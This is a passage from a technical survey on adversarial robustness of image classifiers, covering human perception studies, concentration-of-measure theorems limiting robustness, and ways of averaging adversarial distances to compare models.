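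Their classifier, however, requires access to every image that each class could contain. With a finite training set, the training image nearest to a test image may belong to a different class. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) calls this misalignment. An image can be far from every other class and even farther from the rest of its own. For example, a test picture of a cat might be 0.3 from the nearest dog in the training set and 0.4 from the nearest cat. A nearest-neighbour classifier would label it "dog" even without an attack, despite the seemingly large gap of 0.3.

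Large ℓ∞ gaps are also less impressive than they look. A distance of 0.212 means only that at least one of 3,072 colour values differs by that much. Shifting a photograph by one pixel can easily produce such a difference along a sharp edge.

The smallest distance in a sample can only shrink as the sample grows. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images is closer than 0.22 to a training image with another label. If they are a random sample, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of new images from the same source would be closer than that. This supports what Yang and colleagues expect, that close pairs are too rare to matter on a test set. It doesn't show that the classes are separated everywhere, and the curators of these datasets favoured clear pictures over ambiguous ones.

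Duplicates and wrong labels can greatly change the smallest distance while barely affecting the ceiling. SVHN contains an image that appears twice with different labels, which makes the smallest distance zero but forces a classifier to make only one error in 73,257. Yang and colleagues removed this pair and one very noisy image to get the figure of 0.094. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images. A wrong label can also create a false conflict, such as when one of two 3s is labelled 8, or hide a real one by giving two different digits the same label.

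Outside image recognition, examples with different labels can be very close together. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 datasets and found nearly identical inputs with different labels in five of them, mostly where the features had been reduced to yes-or-no values. In the worst case, at most 68% of the examples could be kept without including such a pair, so no deterministic classifier can exceed 68% robust accuracy on that dataset, even for a perturbation budget of about 0.00001.

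For image networks, the immediate obstacle is extending robustness to new images. Yang and colleagues tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.031. The network withstood a ten-step attack on 93% of the training images but only 44% of the test images. The best of their methods reached 52% on the test images with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. A ten-step attack is fairly weak, so the true figures are probably lower.

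### Changes that people see

These ceilings rely on images that happen to be in a dataset. The 8 nearest to a given 3 usually differs in slant, thickness and position as well as in shape, but an attacker can change the true class by changing only the shape.

For example, when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues enlarged DeepFool's perturbations, a 1 came to look like a 7. Carlini and Wagner measured an average DeepFool distance of 2.11 on another MNIST network, and even three times that is only 6.3, well short of 9. But this is only one image, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues judged for themselves that it looked like a 7.

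Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested the effect with 40 people. Their program shifts and rotates digits from other classes until one lines up closely with the original, then moves the original towards it within the budget. For ℓ0, it groups the pixels where the two digits differ into clusters and copies only some of the clusters. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the result chose the same new digit.

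The table gives the success rate over 100 digits for each kind of change. For images where people's most common answer changed, the last two columns show how often a network also gave the new answer.

| Change | People agreed on a new digit | Ordinary network agreed with people | Network trained against ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 25 pixels | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
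| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

People's answers changed at a perturbation size of 0.3, which is less than half the distance of 0.737 between the closest pair of differently labelled training digits (half is 0.369). The robust network kept its old answer or gave another wrong one every time. Training against larger perturbations made networks agree with people less often, even when the training perturbations were limited to sizes below 0.1.

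One researcher also edited 50 digits by hand. The edits changed people's answers in 26% of cases when each pixel could change by up to 0.3, and in 88% when the limit was 0.4. Lower contrast may explain the jump. With a limit of 0.3, white ink can fade to 0.7 and the black background can brighten to 0.3, which leaves a difference of 0.4. With a limit of 0.4, the difference can shrink to 0.2.

These edited digits also show a problem with certificates. Zhang and colleagues had trained a network with a proof that at least 87% of MNIST test images keep their correct label under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits changed automatically with that limit, the network gave the original label for 96% but matched people's answers for only 63%. On the handmade digits, it matched people's answers for 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the label stays the same, so the network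 is wrong whenever an allowed change alters the true class of an image the proof covers.

A network can learn such excessive stability because features that barely change under perturbation can still predict the dataset's labels. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. This count barely changes under perturbations of 0.4, since most pixels are close to black or white. Training on shifted and rotated digits reduced the problem, but networks trained this way against large perturbations still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

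### Human accuracy at the standard CIFAR-10 budget

On CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance between classes is 0.106, or 27 brightness levels, and the standard perturbation budget is 8 levels. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that even 8 levels can be too many. They trained a network with a robust accuracy of 73.71%, a record at the time, and collected the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled it. Three people and GPT-4 then classified the perturbed images.

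The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four raters named the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters made the same mistake as the network, so the attack had in effect changed the image into one of a different object. The rest showed no clear object.

The people averaged about 64% on the 2,629 perturbed images. Assuming they would classify all the remaining test images correctly, their accuracy on the whole perturbed test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated from many training runs and predicted that networks' accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited data and computing power. They take the agreement between the two figures as a sign that invalid images cause the limit.

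That conclusion needs some caution, partly because all three people belonged to the research team. They scored about 25 percentage points higher on the unperturbed versions of the same images but still got roughly 11% wrong, so about 3 of the 9.5 points missing from their score would have been missing without any attack. On the other hand, the attack was aimed at the network, and perturbations designed to mislead people might lower their accuracy further.

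Even when an attack produces an invalid image, the network may have changed its answer while the image was still valid. AutoAttack may use the whole budget, so a picture that no longer clearly shows a horse after a change of 8 levels might already have fooled the network after 3, when it still did. Removing the 727 invalid images raised the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so invalid images account for only part of the network's errors.

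A later example comes from CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks on a defence that combines a network's answers at several resolutions. Successful perturbations within the same budget of 8 levels quite often changed what people saw too. Observers overwhelmingly saw one altered house as a road and consistently saw an altered sea as a mountain.

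### When insensitivity becomes an error

For each image x, there is a smallest perturbation that changes its true class. Tramèr and colleagues call its size ε*(x). If we ignore images with no clear class, a perfect classifier's minimum distance on x is ε*(x). A classifier with a smaller distance changes its answer on some image whose true class is still the same, and one with a larger distance misses a real change of class.

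No single radius gives the right behaviour in every direction. In one ImageNet picture, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes an ℓ2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size leaves the bird plainly visible. A classifier should ignore the noise, but if it ignores every change of that size, it gets the pineapple wrong. A measure of distance that always placed each image closer to images of its own class than to any others would avoid this problem, but Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding one is as hard as the classification task itself. With such a measure, looking up the nearest labelled example would classify every image correctly.

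Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, measured how large a change people tolerate in photographs. They perturbed 224 × 224 pictures, showed each for 0.2 seconds, and asked people to choose among nine animal categories. Typical ImageNet pictures are about 130 apart in ℓ2, and random noise of up to 30 has little effect on people. Yet perturbations of size 30 made with a robust network moved about 90% of people's answers away from the original category. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size made with an ordinary network had almost no effect.

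A size of 30 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 20 brightness levels. Targeted changes began to work at much smaller sizes, with 10% of answers matching the target category at a size of about 9. Blending in a real picture of that category required a size of 47 for the same effect, which again shows how much nearest-image distances can overstate the robustness the data allow. The short viewing time doesn't seem to explain the result, since varying it from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference. Changing people's answers still took a perturbation about twice as large as changing a comparable robust network's, so the network changed its answer at too small a perturbation on many of these pictures.

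A robust network's boundary is therefore a poor guide to where the true class changes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. The four networks matched individual choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, but the design forces an average of 50%, because exactly one of the two networks can match each choice. The majority of the other participants predicted the same choices 85% to 87% of the time, so the pictures usually had a clear category, and one of the networks was confidently wrong about it. Seventeen other robust networks, not used to make the pictures, agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

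The human studies find that complete insensitivity to perturbations becomes an error at or below some budgets in common use. It is an error for at least a fifth of MNIST digits at an ℓ∞ size of 0.3, and for up to 7% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, yet some defences aim for stability at 32/255. On ImageNet, a change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain, another of the 1,000 classes. The four networks that Reznik and colleagues tested were trained against changes of 4/255.

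## Theorems that put misclassifications close to most inputs

The mean-brightness rule from the second section separates light images from dark ones at a mean of 0.5, and an all-black image of 28 × 28 pixels is 14 away from that boundary in ℓ2. In an image of pure noise, every pixel is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so the mean of the 784 pixels is almost always close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A typical noise image is therefore only about 0.2 from the boundary, and more than 99.9% of noise images are within 1.

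This is an example of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any set of substantial size, such as the set of images that the rule classifies as dark. Several theorems use this to show that most inputs of any classifier have a misclassification nearby. Unlike the elementary result that some perturbation always works, these theorems require assumptions about how the inputs are distributed.

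### The isoperimetric inequality

By the classical isoperimetric inequality, a sphere has the smallest area of all closed surfaces around a given volume. A related inequality applies to regions on the surface of a sphere. If a region covers at least half of the surface, then widening it to include every point within a distance ε makes it at least as large as a half-sphere widened by ε.

In high dimensions, widening a half-sphere slightly makes it cover almost the whole sphere. On a globe of radius 1, widening the northern hemisphere by 0.1, or about 6 degrees of latitude, raises its share of the surface from 50% to 55%. In 784 dimensions, the same step raises it to 99.7%. The squared coordinates of a point on the unit sphere in n dimensions add up to 1, so each averages 1/n. A typical point is therefore about 1/√n above or below the equator, which is 0.036 when n is 784.

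### A theorem for data on a sphere

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, apply this inequality to classifiers. Suppose the inputs lie on the unit sphere in n dimensions, and the classifier gives the label c to at most half of the sphere. (At most one class can have more than half.) Let V_c be the highest density of class c, relative to an even spread over the sphere. A random input from class c is then either misclassified already or within ε of an input with another label, with probability at least

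1 − V_c · √(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2).

The proof has four steps:

1. The label c covers at most half of the sphere, so the region with other labels covers at least half.
2. Widening that region by ε makes it at least as large as a widened half-sphere. This leaves out at most a share √(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the surface.
3. An input of class c is safe only if it and every input within ε of it get the label c. All safe inputs therefore lie in the part left out.
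4. Class c is nowhere more than V_c times as dense as an even spread. The probability that a random member of the class is safe is therefore at most V_c times the share in step 2.

With n = 784 and ε = 0.2, the share in step 2 is about one ten-millionth. So even if a class is in places 100,000 times as dense as a uniform distribution, at most 1% of its inputs are safe. Two random points on this sphere are typically about 1.41 apart, so 0.2 is a fairly short distance. The theorem measures distance along the surface, but it also holds for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances because they are never longer.

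The proof uses the corrupted-instance definition and doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it also covers a perfect classifier. So where the theorem gives a small distance, most inputs of a class are close to inputs whose true class is different.

### The version for images

Images lie in a cube rather than on a sphere. For the cube, Shafahi and colleagues prove that a random input from class c is misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of another label with probability at least

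1 − U_c · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε).

U_c is the highest density of class c, on a scale where a uniform distribution over the cube has density 1. The classifier must again assign label c to at most half of the space.

This formula does not depend on the number of pixels. If two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, U_c is 2, and at least 99.94% of each class is misclassified or within a distance of 1 of an image given the other label. The same bound holds for 28 × 28 images, where the cube's diameter is 28, and for colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, where it is 388. The bound is nearly exact, since 99.95% of noise images lie within 1 of the brightness rule's boundary.

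However, the bound depends on the size of U_c. If every pixel of a class stays within half of its range, the class fills at most 2⁻ⁿ of the cube, so U_c is at least 2ⁿ. For MNIST-sized images, that is about 10²³⁶. The formula then gives a negative probability, which is uninformative, until ε reaches about 9.3. A bound at that distance doesn't help on MNIST, because at least half of the digits already have a digit with another label within a distance of 9.

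The same formula holds in ℓ∞, where it is much weaker because only distances below 0.5 matter. With U_c = 2 and ε = 0.3, it guarantees a change of label within that distance for only 40% of a class. No theorem could guarantee more than 60%, because a rule that checks whether the first pixel is brighter than 0.5 resists changes of 0.3 on 40% of noise images.

A separate theorem covers ℓ0, where the attacker can change up to ε of an input's n values. The probability that a misclassification lies within ε changes of an input from the class is at least 1 − 2U_c · e^(−ε²/n). With U_c = 2, changing 69 of 784 values is enough for 99% of a class, as is changing 950 of 150,528.

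### From a low error rate to nearby errors

Other theorems use a classifier's error rate to limit how far a typical input can be from one the classifier gets wrong. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied two classes of points in 500 dimensions, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million more. Yet an attack that moved points along the inner sphere, so that their true class stayed the same, found errors at an average distance of 0.18. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

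They prove that if a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n.

With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, this limit is 0.10. Doubling the limit requires cutting the error rate to about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. For every network whose error rate they could measure, the distance was close to the limit. The only way to make the networks much more robust on this dataset was therefore to reduce their error rate.

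The distance of 0.18 is less alarming given that the gap between the spheres is only 0.3. By the half-distance bound, no classifier can protect both classes against all perturbations of size 0.15. The errors Gilmer and colleagues found are still real, because they lie on the inner sphere itself.

The theorem does not constrain a classifier that makes no errors. Comparing a point's length with 1.15 classifies every point correctly, and a simpler network with squared activations learned a perfect boundary from unlimited data. With a million training points, the same network made no errors in 20 million tests, but most of the 500 coefficients that define its boundary were wrong. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that its method gives a nearly perfect robust classifier on this dataset from a modest sample. A nearest-neighbour classifier fails because two points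 on the outer sphere are typically 1.84 apart, while points on different spheres are only about 1.64 apart.

Random testing can miss nearby errors in image classifiers too. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart. For the median pair, a gradient attack succeeded on 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images, up to five times as long as the attack's, and only 2.6% of the images were misclassified even once. They also prove that near a flat boundary, the chance that a random perturbation crosses it shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the boundaries here were flat, that chance would be about 10⁻²⁸ per try, so even 2.6% suggests that the real boundaries bend or that the attack overestimated the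 distance to them.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument from spheres to any concentrated space. Suppose that more than 99% of points are within a distance b of any set containing at least half of the probability, and that a classifier is wrong on 1% of points. Then more than 99% of points are within 2b of a misclassified point.

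At least half of all points must be within b of an error. Otherwise, the points farther than b from every error would make up more than half, so more than 99% of all points would be within b of one of those far points. This is impossible, because the errors make up 1% of all points and none of them is within b of a far point. Since the points within b of an error make up at least half of all points, more than 99% of all points are within b of one of them, and therefore within 2b of an error.

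When inputs have many independent features and distance is the number of features changed, most inputs are close to an error even if errors are rare. For example, if inputs have 10,000 independent yes-or-no features and a classifier is wrong on 1% of them, a standard inequality puts 99% of inputs within about 300 changes of an error. With a million features, the distance is about 3,000 changes, which is 0.3% of the features rather than 3%. These proofs don't give an efficient way to find the errors, but *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) describes attacks for independent features whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of features. These results don't directly apply to photographs, because their pixels are far from independent.

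### Images from a smooth generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) allows for dependence between pixels by assuming that a generator produces the images. A generator is a function g that turns a list z of d random numbers, each from a standard normal distribution, into an image. It is smooth with Lipschitz constant L if moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt.

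For normally distributed points, half-spaces grow the least. A set with probability Φ(a) has a probability of at least Φ(a + t) after widening by t. Suppose that the classifier gives no answer on more than half of the images. For each answer, the lists z that lead to a different one then have a probability of at least one half, so after widening by t they cover at least Φ(t). Most lists are therefore a short step from a changed answer, and the corresponding images are at most L times that step apart. Adding up the classes, the share of images whose minimum distance is at most Lt is at least

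1 − √(π/2) · e^(−t²/2).

With t = 2, at least 83% of images have a minimum distance of at most 2L. For two equally common answers, a more exact version of the bound gives 95%. Suppose the images are scaled to have the same average length as z, which is about √d. With L = 1, a perturbation of 2L is about 20% of that average for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000.

The bound is exact when the generator stretches all distances equally and a flat boundary divides the lists z into two halves. A classifier that divides them into a checkerboard of small cells is much less robust. With d = 100 and cells of side 1, more than 99% of lists are within 0.05 of a list that gets a different answer. The theory also implies that perturbations can transfer between networks. If two classifiers disagree on 5% of the images, and neither gives the same answer on more than 45% of them, at least 73% of the images each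 have a perturbation of size at most 2L that changes both classifiers' answers.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the bound with generators trained on SVHN and CIFAR-10, using d = 100. The table gives perturbation sizes at the 25th percentile, divided by the average length of an image. A ceiling of 0.10 means that for any classifier, at least a quarter of the images have a fooling perturbation no larger than 10% of that average length.

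| | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for any classifier | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Measured, perturbed image must come from the generator | 0.031 to 0.033 | 0.005 to 0.008 |
| Measured, any perturbation | 0.004 to 0.014 | 0.0002 to 0.002 |

The ceilings are roughly 25 to 500 times the distances measured for unrestricted perturbations, so they leave room for far more robust classifiers and can't explain why these networks are so easy to fool. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised the distance about tenfold, to 0.002, which is still a fiftieth of the ceiling. When Fawzi and colleagues measured changes to z instead of the image, the ceiling was 2.4 to 6.4 times the measured values. They suspect the ceilings for images are loose because their estimate of the generator's smoothness is too conservative.

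In theory, restricting the attack to images from the generator makes little difference to how robust a classifier can be. Any classifier can be modified to first replace each input with the nearest image that the generator can produce. This leaves its answers on generated images unchanged, and the smallest unrestricted perturbation that fools it is at least half as large as the smallest restricted one.

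The theorem also applies to human vision. If people withstand small perturbations, as most researchers assume, then a very smooth generator with a very large d can't be an accurate model of natural images. One reason is that a smooth generator can turn a cat into a dog gradually, so it must also produce the images in between. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) avoids these in-between images by giving each class its own generator. Its bound then depends on the classifier's error rate. If the classifier gets 5% of each class wrong and the perturbation budget equals L, its robust accuracy is at most about 74%. On generated versions of MNIST and ImageNet, networks trained to be robust still fell far short of the limits.

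### How tightly real images are packed

Shafahi and colleagues used enlarged MNIST digits to test whether having more pixels makes images easier to attack. They replaced each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. This multiplies the ℓ2 distance between any two digits by b, and they prove that the best achievable robustness also grows by a factor of b. A classifier can average each block and treat the result as an ordinary digit, so the extra pixels don't help the attacker. The enlarged digits fill a much smaller share of the cube, which increases U_c and cancels the effect of the added dimensions.

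With ordinary training, networks trained on larger images of digits were much easier to fool. With adversarial training, the robustness curve became about twice as wide each time the side of the image doubled, from 28 to 56 to 112 pixels, as the theorem predicts. The extra weakness of the ordinary networks therefore came from their training.

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, about as many as MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, but networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this partly to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images, which lowers U_c. They suspect that the adversarially trained MNIST networks were close to the limit. By contrast, the ceilings that Bhagoji and colleagues computed from pairs of images allow larger ℓ2 budgets on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

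Researchers can also measure concentration in a dataset directly. They look for a region that contains a given share of the images, such as 1%, but takes in few others when widened by ε. A classifier that was wrong only in this region would have an error rate of 1% and still be robust on most other images. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues found a region containing 1% of the images at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the images. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from an image to the nearest error was only 1.3.

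Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues searched for such regions more systematically in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019). For ℓ∞, they covered dense clusters of images with boxes and used everything outside the boxes as the error region. For ℓ2, they built the region from balls. The table compares their results with those of networks trained to be robust.

| Dataset and budget | Images in the region | After widening | Network's error under attack |
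|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 52.96% |

The first network is close to the best region they found, but the other two are not. A better search can only widen the gap. For an error rate of about 5% on CIFAR-10, the 2019 search found a region that would allow a robust accuracy of about 82% at 8/255. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021), Prescott, Zhang and Evans raised this to above 93% by searching among half-spaces, the regions on one side of a plane.

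Half-spaces work well when the data vary much more in some directions than in others. For normally distributed data in ℓ2, the best half-space has its boundary perpendicular to the direction of greatest spread. Suppose this half-space contains 5% of the data and the standard deviation in that direction is 1. Widening the region by 1 then raises its share to 26%. With a standard deviation of 10, the same widening raises it only to 6%. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration isn't the main cause of the vulnerability of image classifiers. However, their search only finds a region, and training a network to make errors only there could be very difficult or even infeasible.

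### When a robust classifier exists

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) derive what the existence of a robust classifier implies about the data. An input is safe against perturbations of size ε only if it lies at least ε inside the region for its class. In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume lies within ε of its boundary. For example, reducing the radius of a unit ball in 784 dimensions by 0.1 leaves only 0.9⁷⁸⁴ of its volume, or about 10⁻³⁶.

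Pal and colleagues consider inputs in an n-dimensional unit ball. They prove that removing every point within ε of the boundary of a class's region leaves a volume of at most C · e^(−nε), where C is the region's original volume. If a classifier's robust accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then at least one class must have at least a fraction 1 − δ of its members in a set this small. Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated". The term is easy to confuse with concentration of measure, which limits robustness, whereas packing the data into small regions can make robustness possible.

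Two tightly packed classes could still occupy the same small region, so Pal and colleagues add a condition on separation. Suppose each class has a set containing at least 1 − δ of its members, and at most a share γ of its members lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has robust accuracy of at least 1 − δ − γ at budget ε. After resolving any overlaps, it labels everything within ε of a class's set with that class.

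Their example on the unit sphere shows how this avoids the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues. One class lies within 0.1 of a point P, with a density that becomes infinite at P, while the other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. V_c is infinite for the first class, so the theorem guarantees nothing. In 784 dimensions, nearly all of the second class is about 1.57 from P, a quarter of the way round the sphere. A flat boundary at a distance of 0.8 from P then protects all of the first class and all but about a millionth of the second against perturbations of 0.6.

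Shafahi and colleagues partly address the case of data packed onto a thin surface. An attacker can add a little random noise, which spreads the data over a positive volume, so the theorem applies to the noisy images. But in high dimensions, a little noise still leaves U_c very large, so the guaranteed distance to a misclassification may also be large.

These theorems are therefore conditional, and none of them proves that small perturbations can always fool a classifier on real images. Shafahi and colleagues call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the norm and the strength of the attacker. They add that calculating this limit would require the exact distribution of real images, which nobody can know.

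### Theorems from 2025 and 2026

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) assumes that the network's weights are random and makes no assumption about the data. A convolutional network applies the same weights at many positions of its input. If the first layer's weights are random in a suitable way, applying the same rotation to the list of d values at every position doesn't change the probability of any output. In one version of the theorem, the network's activation functions are also odd, meaning that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. At least half of the rotated inputs then give an output of zero or more, and at least half give zero or less.

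An isoperimetric inequality for rotations then implies that a small rotation usually changes the sign of the output. With 99% probability, a change of at most 13/√(d − 2) times the input's length is enough, unless the output was exactly zero. For d = 10,002 this is 13%, but a colour image has only three values per position, and the bound is useless for d = 3. Daniely also proves a version for ReLU networks. Both versions apply to untrained networks, so they can't show how much training could improve robustness.

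The earlier work on conflicts between images counted errors, but networks usually train on cross-entropy. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends that work to cross-entropy and other losses. Suppose an attacker can turn two images from different classes into the same image. A classifier's probabilities for the two classes on that image add up to at most 1, so its average cross-entropy on the pair is at least log 2, or about 0.69. The paper shows how to calculate the lowest possible loss for a whole dataset with many classes. This bound holds for every classifier, but only on the data used to compute it.

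*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) studies how quickly the unavoidable errors added by an attack disappear as the attack radius r shrinks. Suppose a thin strip of class B runs through a region of class A. A classifier can ignore the strip and misclassify the inputs in it, or it can label the strip correctly and let an attacker push inputs across its edges. Either choice adds errors, even for someone who knows the exact distribution of the data.

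The rate at which the worst-case extra error shrinks with the radius r depends on β, which measures how smoothly the probability of a class changes in the least smooth direction, and α, which measures how rare inputs with nearly even odds are. When αβ is less than 1, the error shrinks in proportion to r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)). For example, with β = 1 and α = 0.5, halving the radius cuts the extra error by about 40%. When αβ is greater than 1, halving the radius halves the extra error.

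This is compatible with the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, which can guarantee errors at a fixed distance in any number of dimensions. Zhang and colleagues fix the number of dimensions and let the radius go to zero. They also assume that the data's density stays between two positive limits everywhere in the cube. Photographs don't satisfy this, because most of the cube consists of noise images that no camera would produce.

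## Comparing models by average distance

An unbounded attack should succeed on every image, so its success rate can't show which classifier is more robust, but its distances can. The attack returns one distance per image, and researchers have used several methods to combine these into a single number for each classifier. These methods sometimes produce different rankings.

### Forms of the average

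Szegedy and colleagues averaged the root-mean-square distortion, which is the ℓ2 distance divided by √n for an image with n values.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided by the length of the image instead:

ρ_adv = average over all images x of Δ(x) / ‖x‖₂.

In practice, DeepFool's attack distance replaces Δ(x). For the toy classifier from the first section, the ℓ2 distance at (0.2, 0.2, 0.5) is 0.2. The root-mean-square distortion is therefore 0.2/√3 = 0.115, and the ratio in ρ_adv is 0.2/0.574 = 0.35.

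This ratio depends on how bright the image is. Suppose someone inverts the image to (0.8, 0.8, 0.5) and adapts the classifier to match. The distance is still 0.2, but the image's length rises to 1.24, so the ratio falls to 0.16. MNIST digits are white strokes on black and have a typical length of about 9. Inverting them to black on white would raise the length to about 26 and cut ρ_adv by nearly two thirds without making any digit easier to attack.

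Later papers mostly report the plain mean or median of the distances in a stated norm.

### Choices that change the result

Even with the same formula, the average depends on how we count images that the classifier already gets wrong. The five distances in the first section were 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, where the zero stands for a misclassified image. Suppose a perturbation of 0.5 would change the classifier's answer on that image.

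| Misclassified image | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as zero | 0.34 | 0.3 |
| Left out | 0.425 | 0.35 |
| Counts its distance to any other answer | 0.44 | 0.4 |

Leaving out misclassified images can raise a classifier's average distance when it makes more mistakes. If the classifier also got the image with distance 0.1 wrong, the mean would rise from 0.425 over four images to 0.53 over the remaining three. With errors counted as zero, the mean would fall from 0.34 to 0.32.

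Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measure the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer, even when that answer is wrong. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the less accurate of the two networks they tested had the higher ρ_adv (0.030 compared with 0.023, and 0.0027 compared with 0.0019). Counting the distance as zero for misclassified images would narrow these gaps but probably not reverse them. If the average distance is the same for misclassified images as for the others, the CIFAR-10 scores become 0.023 and 0.020, and the ImageNet scores 0.0015 and 0.0013.

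The 2013 MNIST results of Szegedy and colleagues give a stronger reason for caution, because the largest average distortion, 0.14, belonged to a linear classifier with a test error of 20%. A network with a test error of 1.54% had an average distortion of 0.065. The linear classifier probably had the larger distortion because its very strong weight decay pushed it towards comparing each digit with the average image of every class. This method misclassifies many digits, but it relies on broad differences between the classes, which take a larger perturbation to overcome.

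A constant classifier, the extreme case, has an infinite average distance because no perturbation changes its output. The average stays infinite even if misclassified images count as distance zero, because the images it classifies correctly still have infinite distances.

The measured distance also depends on the units. A distance of 0.2 with pixels from 0 to 1 becomes 51 with pixels from 0 to 255. Many programs also subtract an average from each pixel and divide by the standard deviation before the image enters the network. On CIFAR-10 the standard deviation is about a quarter, so distances measured after this step are about four times as large. Rescaling the pixels doesn't change ρ_adv, but subtracting the average does, because it changes the image's length.

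The choice of norm can greatly change how models rank. Among 20 CIFAR-10 networks that Scionis and colleagues measured in 2026, the one with the largest mean ℓ∞ distance ranked 16th by mean ℓ2 distance.

The choice of attack can also affect the comparison, if the attack overestimates distances more on some networks than on others. In tests by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, robust training increased the median distance for an ImageNet network about 4.4 times when measured with DeepFool, but 8.9 times when measured with SuperDeepFool. SuperDeepFool found much shorter perturbations on the ordinary network.

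### The robustness curve

The robustness curve shows all the distances. Its height ρ(ε) is the robust accuracy at budget ε. The curve starts at the clean accuracy and drops by 1/N at the distance of each of the N images. The median distance is the budget at which the curve falls to one half.

The mean distance is the area under the curve. To prove this, let dᵢ be the distance of image i, with zero for a misclassified image, and let [dᵢ > ε] be 1 if dᵢ is greater than ε and 0 otherwise. As ε grows from zero, this term stays at 1 until ε reaches dᵢ and is 0 from then on, so the area under it is dᵢ × 1 = dᵢ. The curve is the average of these terms, which gives

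∫ ρ(ε) dε = (1/N) Σᵢ ∫ [dᵢ > ε] dε = (1/N) Σᵢ dᵢ,

with ε running from zero to infinity. One can also picture each image as a horizontal bar of length dᵢ and height 1/N. Stacking the bars with the longest at the bottom draws the curve, and their total area is the mean. If one leaves misclassified images out of the mean, it equals the area divided by the clean accuracy.

One large distance can outweigh several small ones in an average. If model A has distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7 on four images, and model B has 0.6 on all four, model A has the higher average (1.0 versus 0.6), even though smaller perturbations fool it on three of the four images.

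| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Median distance | 0.1 | 0.6 |
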